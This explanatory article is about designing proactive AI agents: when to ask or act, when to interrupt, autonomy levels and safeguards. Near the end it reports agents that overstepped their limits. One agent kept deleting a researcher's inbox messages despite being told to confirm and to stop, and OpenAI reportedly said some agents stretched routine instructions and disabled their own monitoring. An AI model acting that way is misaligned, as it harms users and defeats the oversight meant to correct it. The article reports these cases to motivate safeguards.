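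Designers can allow for this in the calculation by counting the loss of future goodwill as part of the harm from a false alarm. In the lunch example, the value of a needless question might fall from 0.8 on the first day to 0.6 after a week of them, which would raise the threshold for asking from 0.31 to 0.47. Tang and colleagues' survey suggests adding a budget for interruptions, which prevents an agent from making dozens of offers that each look justified on their own.

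It is harder to learn from experience when to offer help. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent can see when someone rejects an offer, but if it stays silent it usually can't tell whether they wanted help. If it learns to maximize acceptances, it may favor offers that are easy to accept and neglect people who need something harder. LookOut could partly tell when it should have offered help, because users who wanted an appointment would soon open the calendar themselves, and it recorded that. A personal agent that fails to mention an overcharge on a bill may never learn of its mistake, because the user may not notice the overcharge either.

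### Plans with many steps

LookOut made one decision for each message, while an LLM agent that organizes a trip may make dozens. If a plan has ten steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, the chance that the whole plan is right is about 60%. A rule applied to each step separately could allow the agent to take all ten without asking. But asking before every step would make the agent hardly worth using.

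The same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions, although the calculation is much harder. One question about the budget may settle the flight, the hotel and the restaurant, so asking it early is worth more than its effect on the flight alone would suggest. Waiting is also valuable because someone who has just opened the lunch invitation may open the calendar or delete the message within seconds, and the agent will then know what they want. Tang and colleagues therefore treat silence as a chance to observe more and act later, which makes it worth more than in the earlier lunch example, where the assistant can decide only once.

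Nobody can calculate the exact best policy for an agent that works in ordinary language, because there are too many possible intentions and replies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system instead uses a language model to generate guesses about what the user might mean and how they would answer a question, and it looks only one exchange ahead. This is a sensible compromise, but it can undervalue a question whose benefit appears much later in the plan.

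An assistant can also cope with uncertainty by doing less. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week in the calendar and let them choose. An LLM agent can do the same by preparing a draft without sending it. Suppose that leaving a draft where the user will find it is worth 0.9 if they want it, because most of the work is done, and 0.85 if they don't, because they can ignore it. With the other values from the lunch example, the draft is the best choice when the probability that they want it is between 0.23 and 0.87, and asking is never best.

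Doing less helps only if the agent recognizes when less is wanted. Oh and colleagues ran simulations with nine models in which each user had a preference for how far the agent should go with each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52% of the time, and the others matched it 39% to 51% of the time. With more time to reason, one of the other models did better work, but it soon stopped getting better at matching users' preferences.

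### How current agents decide

Developers of LLM agents mostly handle this decision by writing fixed rules, prompting the language model to decide, or training a separate model, called a gate, to decide whether the agent should speak or act. Many systems combine these methods. Muse's checks before sensitive steps sound like a fixed rule that applies regardless of what the model predicts the user wants. It is much less clear how Muse, Dots and Duet choose which unprompted suggestions to make, so the comparisons below come from research systems.

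Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they are poor at detecting when someone wants help. Liu and colleagues tested how well different methods could distinguish moments that needed help from those that didn't. A simple set of rules scored 59%, compared with 74% for their graph model, a trained gate, and 50% for guessing. The rules were no better than guessing at identifying moments when people would reject every suggestion, while the gate scored 64%.

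Prompting is the easiest method to add to an existing agent, but it is less reliable. Dong and colleagues found that models told to ask questions when needed did better than models that never asked, but their performance was inconsistent and worse than with more structured methods. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer questions as they spent more effort on reasoning, and were poor at judging when another question would help. A model that reasons better therefore won't necessarily check with the user more often when it should.

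Liu and colleagues also compared prompting with their gate across the same 14 language models. F1 scores averaged 12.7 points higher with the gate, but much of the gain came from its list of relevant files and programs, so the result doesn't show that a separate gate is much better at timing. The researchers found clearer evidence against simply showing a suggestion whenever a model produces one. A small model used this way was no better than guessing at choosing the moment. Models can nearly always think of something to suggest, so a suggestion is little evidence that anyone wants it.

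A trained gate can be small and fast. PRISM uses an 8-billion-parameter model and makes most decisions quickly. It adds a slower round of reasoning only when its estimate is close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. This selective reasoning raised the F1 score from 83% to 88%, slightly more than slow reasoning in every case did. About 23% of PRISM's offers were false alarms, less than half the share for GPT-4o with only a prompt. But GPT-4o is an old model, and for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, the share was 28% without a gate.

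Agents that calculate the value of a question to decide whether to ask or act have done well against agents that rely on prompts or trained policies. On simulated household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. The users in these tests were language models, which don't get tired of answering.

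Dong and colleagues' system matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each task. In a guessing game, the best confidence cut-off fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for asking questions rose, so a cut-off that suited one user could be wrong for another. Their system needed no such tuning, but it did worse than the best alternative when the penalty was very high. At the highest penalty they tried, it still asked too much and scored lower than an agent that never asked. Working for a user who hates interruptions is much like working under that penalty, so a deployer should test that case separately and let users turn questions off.

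## Choosing when to interrupt

An assistant with something worth saying can still wait for a better moment. Someone who has just sent an email may be glad to hear about a cheaper flight, but the same message could break their concentration if they were halfway through adding up a column of figures.

### What an interruption costs

Interruption cost is the lost time, errors and annoyance caused by drawing a person away from a task. Researchers measure it by timing how long people take to get back to work, counting their mistakes, and asking how annoyed or stressed they feel. An interruption may look harmless on one of these measures and bad on another.

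In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) tested how much the timing of an interruption matters. Fifty people did 18 short tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words in a table and filling in a registration form. Twelve times, a window appeared with a second task, which was to choose a headline for a news story or decide whether to trade a stock. All participants did the same amount of work, but for half of them the window covered a task they were about halfway through, and for the other half it appeared just after they had finished one.

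People interrupted mid-task made about two errors for every ten tasks, compared with one for the other group. They rated the interruptions 11.4 for annoyance on a scale from 1 to 25, compared with 7.3, and their anxiety rose almost twice as much. They also made just as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on the interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people kept some of their attention free for the next interruption. If so, an assistant that interrupts at unpredictable moments also does some harm between interruptions.

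The effect on speed is less clear. People in the mid-task group took 3% to 27% longer on tasks with an interruption than on tasks without one, depending on the kind of task. The two groups' overall times didn't differ significantly, although the paper's abstract presents the 3% to 27% as a difference between the groups.

Interruptions still annoyed people when they came at the end of a task. People disliked them more after a hard task, and one participant wanted a break first. An assistant should probably wait briefly after a hard task before interrupting.

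Real work rarely comes in 30-second tasks with a clear end. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged what 27 Microsoft employees did on their computers over two weeks. They received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. Within 15 seconds, they switched to the email program after 41% of email alerts and to the messaging program after 71% of instant-message alerts.

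After switching, they stayed away from their earlier work for eight to ten minutes on average, because they also looked at other messages and programs. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to get back to concentrated work on it. In 27% of cases this last stage took more than two hours. They returned sooner if the window they had left was still mostly visible, which is a good reason to keep an agent's messages small.

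The alerts probably didn't cause all of this delay. People who waited several minutes before responding, presumably until it suited them, took about as long to get back to work. Everyone the researchers interviewed also said they habitually checked email without an alert.

Mark (2008) reports a similar figure from observing office workers, who took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to resume interrupted work. They had typically worked on about two other things in between, so the figure is not the time a person needs to regain concentration. Both studies suggest that a message that takes ten seconds to read can keep people away from a task for much longer, mainly because it gives them a chance to start something else.

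### Faster work and more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interruptions can make people faster. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, played a human resources manager returning from vacation to a full inbox. They answered 12 emails without interruption and 24 while a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes. For half of those 24, the supervisor asked about human resources, and for the other half about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

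| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer 12 emails, not counting the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People made no more errors when the supervisor interrupted them, and their emails were just as polite. Mark and colleagues think people worked faster and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. A company that measured only speed and errors would conclude that the interruptions did no harm, because it would miss the increase in stress after about 20 minutes.

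Related questions were also about as stressful as unrelated ones. The main advantage of LLM agents over the Office Assistant is that their messages are more relevant, which makes the messages more useful but apparently doesn't make the interruptions much less stressful.

In *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), Conard and Marsh got nearly the opposite result. They gave 110 students a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle. Uninterrupted students were 26% faster than those with one four-minute interruption and 30% faster than those with four one-minute interruptions. Stress was low in all three groups. One possible reason for the difference is that people can save time on email by writing shorter replies, but a jigsaw has no similar shortcut. People may also care less about a puzzle than about a supervisor who keeps calling.

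Annoying interruptions matter to a deployer even when they don't harm people's work. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) cites evidence that annoying notifications lead people to uninstall apps.

### Four ways to deliver an interruption

In 1999, the researcher Daniel McFarlane compared four ways for software to interrupt someone. It can interrupt at once, as Word's letter prompt did. It can negotiate, by signaling that it has a message and letting the person decide when to look, as the Office Assistant did with the light bulb in its window. It can go through a mediator, a program that estimates when the person is free and holds the message until then. Or it can interrupt on a schedule, such as once an hour.

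McFarlane found no single best way to interrupt people. Letting them negotiate when to handle an interruption generally worked best, except when even a short delay mattered. The main task in the experiment required continuous attention, and Bailey and Konstan note that interrupting it made people worse at both that task and the interrupting one. Someone writing a report can stop more easily, so they may benefit less from choosing when to handle an interruption.

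Negotiation also fails if people never look at what the software offers. *Supporting Computer-Mediated Collaboration through User Customized Agents* (Ducksworth, 2001) describes software that advised groups working together over a network. Many users complained that the advice was intrusive, so the developers made it available only on request. Users were happier, but they consulted it less and their performance gradually declined.

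Ducksworth then let some groups set up their own advisory agents. These groups did slightly better than groups with standard agents or none, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The groups with agents seldom opened the advice when the software notified them of it. The advice may not have been very useful, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will come back to a message they have put off.

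LookOut used the length of a message to decide how many seconds to wait before offering help. Horvitz based this timing on how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The delay followed an S-shaped curve. It grew slowly for short messages, faster for medium ones, and then leveled off, perhaps because people skim long messages. LookOut could also learn a particular user's timing, or wait for a fixed period that the user had chosen.

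The same idea matters more for an LLM agent, which can process a long email before the user has finished the first sentence. If the agent makes a suggestion as soon as it has a useful one, it will often interrupt the user while they are still reading.

### How well LLM agents choose the moment

The JetBrains field study of 15 professional developers compared suggestions made between tasks with suggestions made during them. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at natural boundaries, such as just after committing finished changes to their code. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after declining an edit. This fits Bailey and Konstan's results, but timing may not fully explain the difference, because someone who has just declined one of the AI's edits may not want another suggestion at any time.

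Conversations have no marker that software can detect as easily as a commit. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 89 people who chatted online in groups of two to four about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as details of affordable restaurants. For each message, group members marked the best point in the conversation to send it and the range of points they would have found acceptable. The researchers then tested whether 15 language models could place the messages well.

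| | Acceptable to at least one participant | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Models deciding live | 51% | 46% |
| Outsiders deciding live | 54% | 40% |

When the models could see the whole conversation before choosing, 93% of their placements were acceptable to at least one person. So they could recognize a good moment in hindsight but could not wait for one during a live conversation. Only 1% of their live placements came too late for everyone. In 93% of their written justifications for speaking, the models argued only that the message was relevant at that point. They considered whether a later moment might be better in about one in 700.

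The decision procedure also encourages early mistakes. The models answered yes or no after every turn, and the first yes was final, so the small chances of a mistaken yes at each turn added up. An agent that checks all day whether to interrupt has the same problem.

People are bad at this too. The outsiders did only slightly better than the models, and the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched a participant's ideal point more often than they did (33% against 24%). Part of the difficulty is that the participants marked their preferences with hindsight, while nobody knows during a conversation where it is going. Even so, Wang and colleagues sensibly suggest that agents should explicitly compare speaking now with waiting, and developers can try this with little effort.

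Software can also decide when to offer help by measuring signs that a person is struggling. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while software tracked their mouse movements and the electrical conductance of their skin, which changes with stress and effort. When these signals suggested that someone was struggling, a window offered an explanation from a language model. After each question, the software adjusted how readily it would offer help. For example, it offered help more readily after someone answered incorrectly without help, and less readily after someone refused help and answered correctly.

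Each participant also used a version that made these adjustments backwards and one that made them at random. People answered 62% of questions correctly with the proper adjustments, 51% with the backward ones and 55% with the random ones. They accepted 68% of offers from the proper version, 39% from the backward one and 44% from the random one.

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 21 percentage points, but they compare the best version with an initial calibration round, in which people got 41% right. Comparing it with the other versions gives a better estimate of the benefit of timing, 7 to 11 points. Even this gain may partly reflect more help, because people accepted about ten explanations from the best version and six or seven from the others. The adjustments also depended on knowing whether each answer was correct. A personal agent seldom has that information, and few people will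 want to wear electrodes on two fingers for everyday tasks such as email.

### Interruption budgets

Good timing doesn't help much if an agent asks too many questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with limits of one to three questions per task. Without a limit, the models asked about 2.8 questions per task.

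The researchers scored each question's burden on the user from one to three. They gave higher scores to questions that were hard to read or unnecessary, for instance because the user had already answered them or the agent could have looked up the answer.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of the unlimited agent's score kept | Share of the improvement from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
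| One | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Agents allowed only one question lost about half of what they could gain by asking, as the last column shows. The loss looks small in the third column because agents that asked nothing already got much of that score.

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, so a deployer who wants fewer questions should set a firm limit. The right limit depends on the model. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 32 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained fewer than six points.

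Two human annotators also compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher calculated burden more tiring 75% of the time. Unnecessary questions explained most of this, and question length explained very little. Agents that checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by a further 13%, with little loss in performance.

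The simulated users in the main experiment couldn't lose patience. A budget also doesn't control when an agent asks its questions. An agent limited to two questions could ask both while the user is on an important phone call.

### Approval requests and competing agents

An agent that works in the background can collect its results for a daily summary, as Claude Duet does with its morning briefing, instead of reporting each one immediately. Much of what a personal agent does, such as comparing insurance prices, can wait.

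But agents that act also introduce approval requests, which ask the user's permission before the agent takes a step. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001) observed that software typically interrupts as soon as it needs a user's input. Asking immediately limits the delay, since the software can't continue until someone answers. Users could usually ignore the Office Assistant's tips without consequence, but ignoring an approval request may leave a flight unbooked.

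An approval request is also harder to deal with than most alerts, because the user has to leave their own work and understand a task they haven't been doing. If an agent asks "Shall I accept the revised quote?", the user may need to know who sent it, what changed and what happens if they refuse. The agent should include these details in the request so the user doesn't have to search their email for them.

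People may also rush their answers when interrupted. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, people finished the interrupting task about 15% faster when it came in the middle of other work, though the difference was only marginally significant. A rushed answer does little harm when the user is choosing a headline, but it could be expensive when they are approving a payment. This is another reason to doubt that approval requests protect the user.

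Zhang and colleagues' budgets don't solve this problem, because they exempt confirmations that a company's rules require. An agent could therefore keep to a budget of one question and still ask for ten approvals. A deployer should count both questions and approvals when estimating the burden on users. The agent can reduce that burden by working on other parts of the task while it waits, and by asking for several approvals together.

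Several agents can overwhelm a person even if each behaves reasonably. Suppose someone has one agent for household errands, another for code and a third for work email, and each may interrupt three times an hour. Together they could interrupt about every seven minutes, more often than the email and message alerts in Iqbal and Horvitz's study. If all three wait for a natural break, they may also choose the same one, such as when the person finishes a report, and send three messages at once.

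Each person should therefore have one interruption budget, with a single queue shared by all their agents. A phone's operating system could manage this queue, but companies would have to let it delay their messages, and each has a reason to get its own agent noticed first. None of the 2026 experiments on timing and budgets tested competing agents, so we don't know how well a shared queue would work.

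### Clearing an inbox

Suppose an agent sorts 60 emails while its user writes a report. It can archive 40 without asking. It drafts replies to another 12 but needs the user's approval to send them. The other eight, including one from a customer who wants an answer by 11 a.m., need a decision from the user. That leaves the agent with 20 emails to ask about.

| Method | What the owner sees | Advantage | Main risk |
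|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Each request as it comes up | The customer can get a quick answer | Constant interruptions to the report |
| Negotiated | A small counter of waiting requests | The owner chooses when to answer | The owner doesn't look until after 11 |
| Mediated | Requests when the owner seems to pause | Fewer interruptions in mid-sentence | The agent mistakes thinking for a pause |
| Scheduled | One list at noon | Only one interruption | The customer's deadline has passed |

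If the agent works through the inbox in an hour and asks each of its 20 questions as soon as it arises, it will interrupt every three minutes on average. That is close to the rate that raised stress in Mark and colleagues' experiment. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds and getting back to the report takes another minute. Answering the questions separately would then take 30 minutes, while answering them in a single list would take 11.

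The time saved could be smaller, because four short interruptions didn't slow people down significantly more than one long one in Conard and Marsh's experiment. A single list would still give the owner long periods when they know nothing will interrupt them, which may reduce errors if Bailey and Konstan are right that people hold attention in reserve.

The best design for this inbox probably combines a scheduled list with one interruption. Nineteen of the requests can go into the noon list, with a counter for anyone who wants to look earlier. The agent can raise the customer's email at the first pause, or at 10:30 if it hasn't detected one. The owner also needs to trust that urgent messages will get through, because an owner who keeps checking the list for emergencies gains little from it. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) point out that people have to make more effort to stay informed without notifications.

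Older systems for managing interruptions could estimate whether someone was busy, but were poor at judging which messages couldn't wait. A language model can find an 11 a.m. deadline in a customer's email. But advertisements also use urgent language, such as "act now", so the agent should consider who sent a message and what would happen if the owner answered it later, as well as how urgent it sounds.

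## Setting what the agent may do without asking

An agent that never asks first will eventually do something its user didn't want, but asking about every step leaves the user with much of the work. Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated in 1997 how much people should hand over to software. Some of the problems they raised are more serious now that agents can spend money and send messages.

### The 1997 debate

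Shneiderman and Maes debated twice, at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January and at CHI 97, a large conference on human-computer interaction, in March. The published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), give both sides. Shneiderman also makes his case in a paper, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*.

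Shneiderman starts from the premise that people want software they can predict and control, because they want to feel they did the job themselves. Most of his evidence was about people avoiding automation, such as pilots who switch off automatic systems they can't follow.

Shneiderman argued that agents threaten this even if they are usually right. After an unexpected change, people have to stop and work out what happened, and then they worry about the next one. The software could ask first, but he thought its questions might also disrupt people's thinking and annoy them.

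Agents also make it less clear who is responsible. Shneiderman complained that agent designers avoided the subject of responsibility and rarely gave people a way to monitor what an agent was doing. Newspapers already wrote as if computers were to blame for failures that programmers or operators had caused.

Shneiderman argued that better visual tools could meet the need that agents were supposed to meet. One such tool, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as colored points arranged by year and popularity. When someone moved a slider to exclude long films, the display changed within a tenth of a second. For repetitive work, Shneiderman wanted people to be able to record and replay their own actions.

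If visual tools can do the job, people have no reason to put up with unpredictable software. Otherwise, they have to choose between using an agent and leaving the job undone.

Maes thought that anyone with too much to do eventually has to delegate. People had more to keep track of than before, and less training in using computers. A film database is orderly enough to lay out on a screen, but the Web isn't, because it changes all the time and has no common structure. There are also jobs people don't want to do themselves. Maes wouldn't repair a car engine, however good the controls were.

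Maes answered the worry about losing control with the example of a car owner, who tells a mechanic what to fix and leaves the details to them without giving up all control. Users should be able to understand what an agent does, take a task back, and work without the agent when they prefer.

Maes's reply on responsibility was weaker. She said that people should answer for their agents and that the problem was no different from other software. That doesn't explain how people can answer for actions they never saw. Her position statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) had even presented no longer "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes" as an advantage.

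Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the debate format suggested. Maes said that agents need a good ordinary interface alongside them and that the most successful agents had no visible character. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes's closing slide, on users' understanding and control, could have been Shneiderman's own, Shneiderman said. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to working on different problems, since Shneiderman mostly built tools for professionals with well-organized data and Maes built them for untrained people on the Web.

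Maes's group had built several working agents, and Maes had helped found Firefly, a company whose software recommended films. But successful agents were still "very rare" in the field as a whole, according to CHI 97's own announcement, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997).

Both have since moved further toward the middle. In the 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman argues that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. In 1997, Maes wasn't troubled that people who delegate a job never learn to do it. But she later co-wrote *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT felt less ownership of them than people who wrote unaided.

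### Autonomy, and how it feels

An agent's actual autonomy is what it can do without anyone's permission. Perceived autonomy is how independently its user thinks it acts, and perceived control is how able the user feels to direct, stop and undo what it does. Giving an agent more freedom doesn't necessarily make it seem more independent or make its user feel less in control.

At the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was using it to photograph the event. Most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the center of the frame, often a poster behind the speakers.

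The camera had complete autonomy over the focus. But few people think of a camera as acting independently, and Wexelblat, who pointed it and pressed the button, presumably felt in control until the pictures came back. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among Wexelblat, the manufacturer, and himself, since he hadn't explained how the focus worked.

A personal agent can have the opposite problem. One that writes in a friendly first person and makes five suggestions a day may seem very independent, even if it can't do anything until someone presses a button. To find out what an agent can do, a deployer therefore has to check its permissions rather than ask users whether they feel in control.

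### The levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of automation in 1978. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised it in 2000. In that version it has ten levels:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
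| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it. This makes the scale much more useful for agents, because most errands include all four steps.

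Suppose an airline cancels someone's flight home and emails them. Their agent could rebook the trip, but it doesn't need the same freedom at each step.

**Finding options.** The agent reads the email, checks the calendar and searches for other flights. Level 7 seems reasonable because searching doesn't change anything. The main objection is privacy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 98% were more willing to let an agent read things than to grant other permissions. Yet 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. A "read only" permission can cover both a timetable and a medical letter, so the agent's settings should separate them.

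When choosing a flight, the agent can compare prices and arrival times, but it may not know whether its user would rather get home at 2 a.m. or pay for a hotel. Level 4 suits this step, perhaps with the second-best flight listed underneath.

If the airline offers a free change that the user can reverse, the agent could make it and report afterwards. A nonrefundable $400 ticket calls for level 5, since an action that nobody can undo needs much more certainty. Level 6 is more convenient, with a message such as "I'll book the 7:40 in one hour unless you stop me," but it is safe only if the user can cancel later, because the user's phone may be off. Level 6 treats silence as a yes, unlike LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, which treated it as a no.

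The agent could message the user's family at level 7 if the user has agreed to that in advance. It should probably get approval before messaging a client. It should message people only after the airline has confirmed the booking, or it may give them the wrong arrival time.

Oh and colleagues' simulations of proactive agents include a similar errand, in which the agent prepares a new booking overnight, asks for approval in the morning and then books the flight.

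The scale only describes who decides, so a web search and a bank transfer can both be at level 7. An agent with a single setting for "high autonomy" would treat them alike. Levels are also hard for users to apply. An early version of the developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used five levels named after the user's role, from "operator" to "observer." Testers found these slow and difficult to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. A settings page will probably work better if it names actions, such as "may change flights if the change is free."

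### What more autonomy does to users

People seem to object less to autonomy itself than to an agent going further than they allowed. Oh and colleagues asked 30 participants to choose between agents whose work was equally good. In 88% of comparisons, participants preferred the agent that went only as far as its user wanted. One participant trusted an agent less because it hadn't followed the user's instructions, even though it had done no serious damage.

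This makes it important to know how far each person wants an agent to go. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. They gave agents the most autonomy in testing and the least in planning, but the kind of work explained only 2% of the variation in their answers, while differences between developers explained 28%. Even in testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision.

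The other 70% of the variation includes cases where one developer trusts an agent with documentation and another trusts it with debugging. Setting one default for each type of task will therefore suit many users badly, and so will sorting users into "cautious" and "relaxed." Users need to be able to change the setting for a particular kind of action.

Autonomy also changes the work left to people. Of the developers surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. But 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities, such as tracking an agent's changes across several files, very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it hard to monitor an agent while doing something else were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The survey can't show whether one caused the other, and it left out anyone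 who had given up on agents.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on perceived control. In its experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

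One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that a language model had picked, including all seven extra ones. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Extra actions blocked | Requests seen | Total time |
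|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Approving what a model picked out | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Writing rules first | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

People in all three groups felt highly in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably, even though those who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest extra actions. A company could therefore add a page of permission settings and see users report feeling in control without making them any safer.

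### When a wrong guess does damage

In 1997, Maes told a questioner that it would be very hard to build agents that were always right, so the MIT group concentrated on tasks where an error "is not very costly," such as recommending a web page. The Office Assistant's mistakes were also minor, since a wrong guess usually meant an irritating interruption and a click.

Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold used goods for people, was the MIT group's closest project to today's agents. An owner could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and stop after two months. The agents negotiated by themselves, but the worst likely outcome was a CD sold for $3 less than the asking price.

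A personal agent with access to an inbox and a bank card can send emails, buy things and delete messages. The argument that an agent may act without asking because its mistakes do little harm applies to these actions only if someone sets limits as firm as Kasbah's price floor.

Limits on what an agent may do should be built into the software that carries out its actions, because an agent can misinterpret or disregard an instruction in ordinary language. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. In October 2026, OpenAI said that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as wider permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. If the limit is in the software, a payment service can reject any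 charge over $100, however the agent interprets its user's instructions.

### Comparing the safeguards

Deployers have several ways to limit the damage, and each leaves something uncovered:

| Safeguard | In the flight errand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by type of action | The agent searches freely but asks before it pays | People may approve without reading |
| Spending limit | The agent can spend up to $100 on changes | Doesn't cover messages, deletions or private data |
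| Preview | The user sees the flight, the price and the message to the client | Takes attention, and may leave out what matters |
| Undo | The user can cancel within 24 hours | Someone has to notice the mistake in time |
| Log | The user can check who received which message | Works only after the event |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs, and whether an agent needs approval depends on the type of action. By default, agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They have to ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's files. The limit on writing also protects the permissions, because an agent that could edit its own settings file might remove the requirement to ask.

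This approach depends on sorting actions correctly, which is harder when an agent uses tools from many companies. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and stopped 4% that they should have let through. Asking the user whenever the model's confidence was low only reduced the misses to 11%, because its wrong answers often had high confidence. The test used ordinary tools, so one with a deliberately misleading description could do more damage.

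A spending limit needs no attention from the user and works even if the agent has completely misunderstood the task. But a limit per purchase isn't enough, because an agent allowed to spend $50 at a time could make 20 purchases overnight and spend $1,000. There should also be a daily limit.

Previews come closest to direct manipulation because they let people see a result before it happens. They may also make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Those developers may simply be careful people, but a preview at least gives a careful person something to check. It should show an action's effect, such as "deletes 340 emails, including 12 from your lawyer," and not just the command.

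Undo is the best safeguard for actions that allow it, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. Designers can extend it by having the agent move files to a trash folder instead of deleting them, or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. Undo can't help once a client has read the message. It also can't make a disclosed secret private again, so designers need to limit beforehand which private information the agent can read, even though reading changes nothing.

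Logs help people find out what went wrong and correct it. They should come from the software that carried out the actions, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. But only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions, while 63% required approval or a warning before risky ones.

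Approval is therefore the more popular safeguard, and it is also the one that relies most on people paying attention.

### Whether people read approval requests

Many people admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, which allowed more than one answer, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People are probably less careful than these figures suggest, since they tend to overstate how conscientious they are.

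Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't significant. This may be because an approval request holds up the work until the developer answers it, whereas they can study code for as long as they want.

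Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved requests without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and face more requests. A deployer shouldn't expect a warning or a training course to make people check requests more closely.

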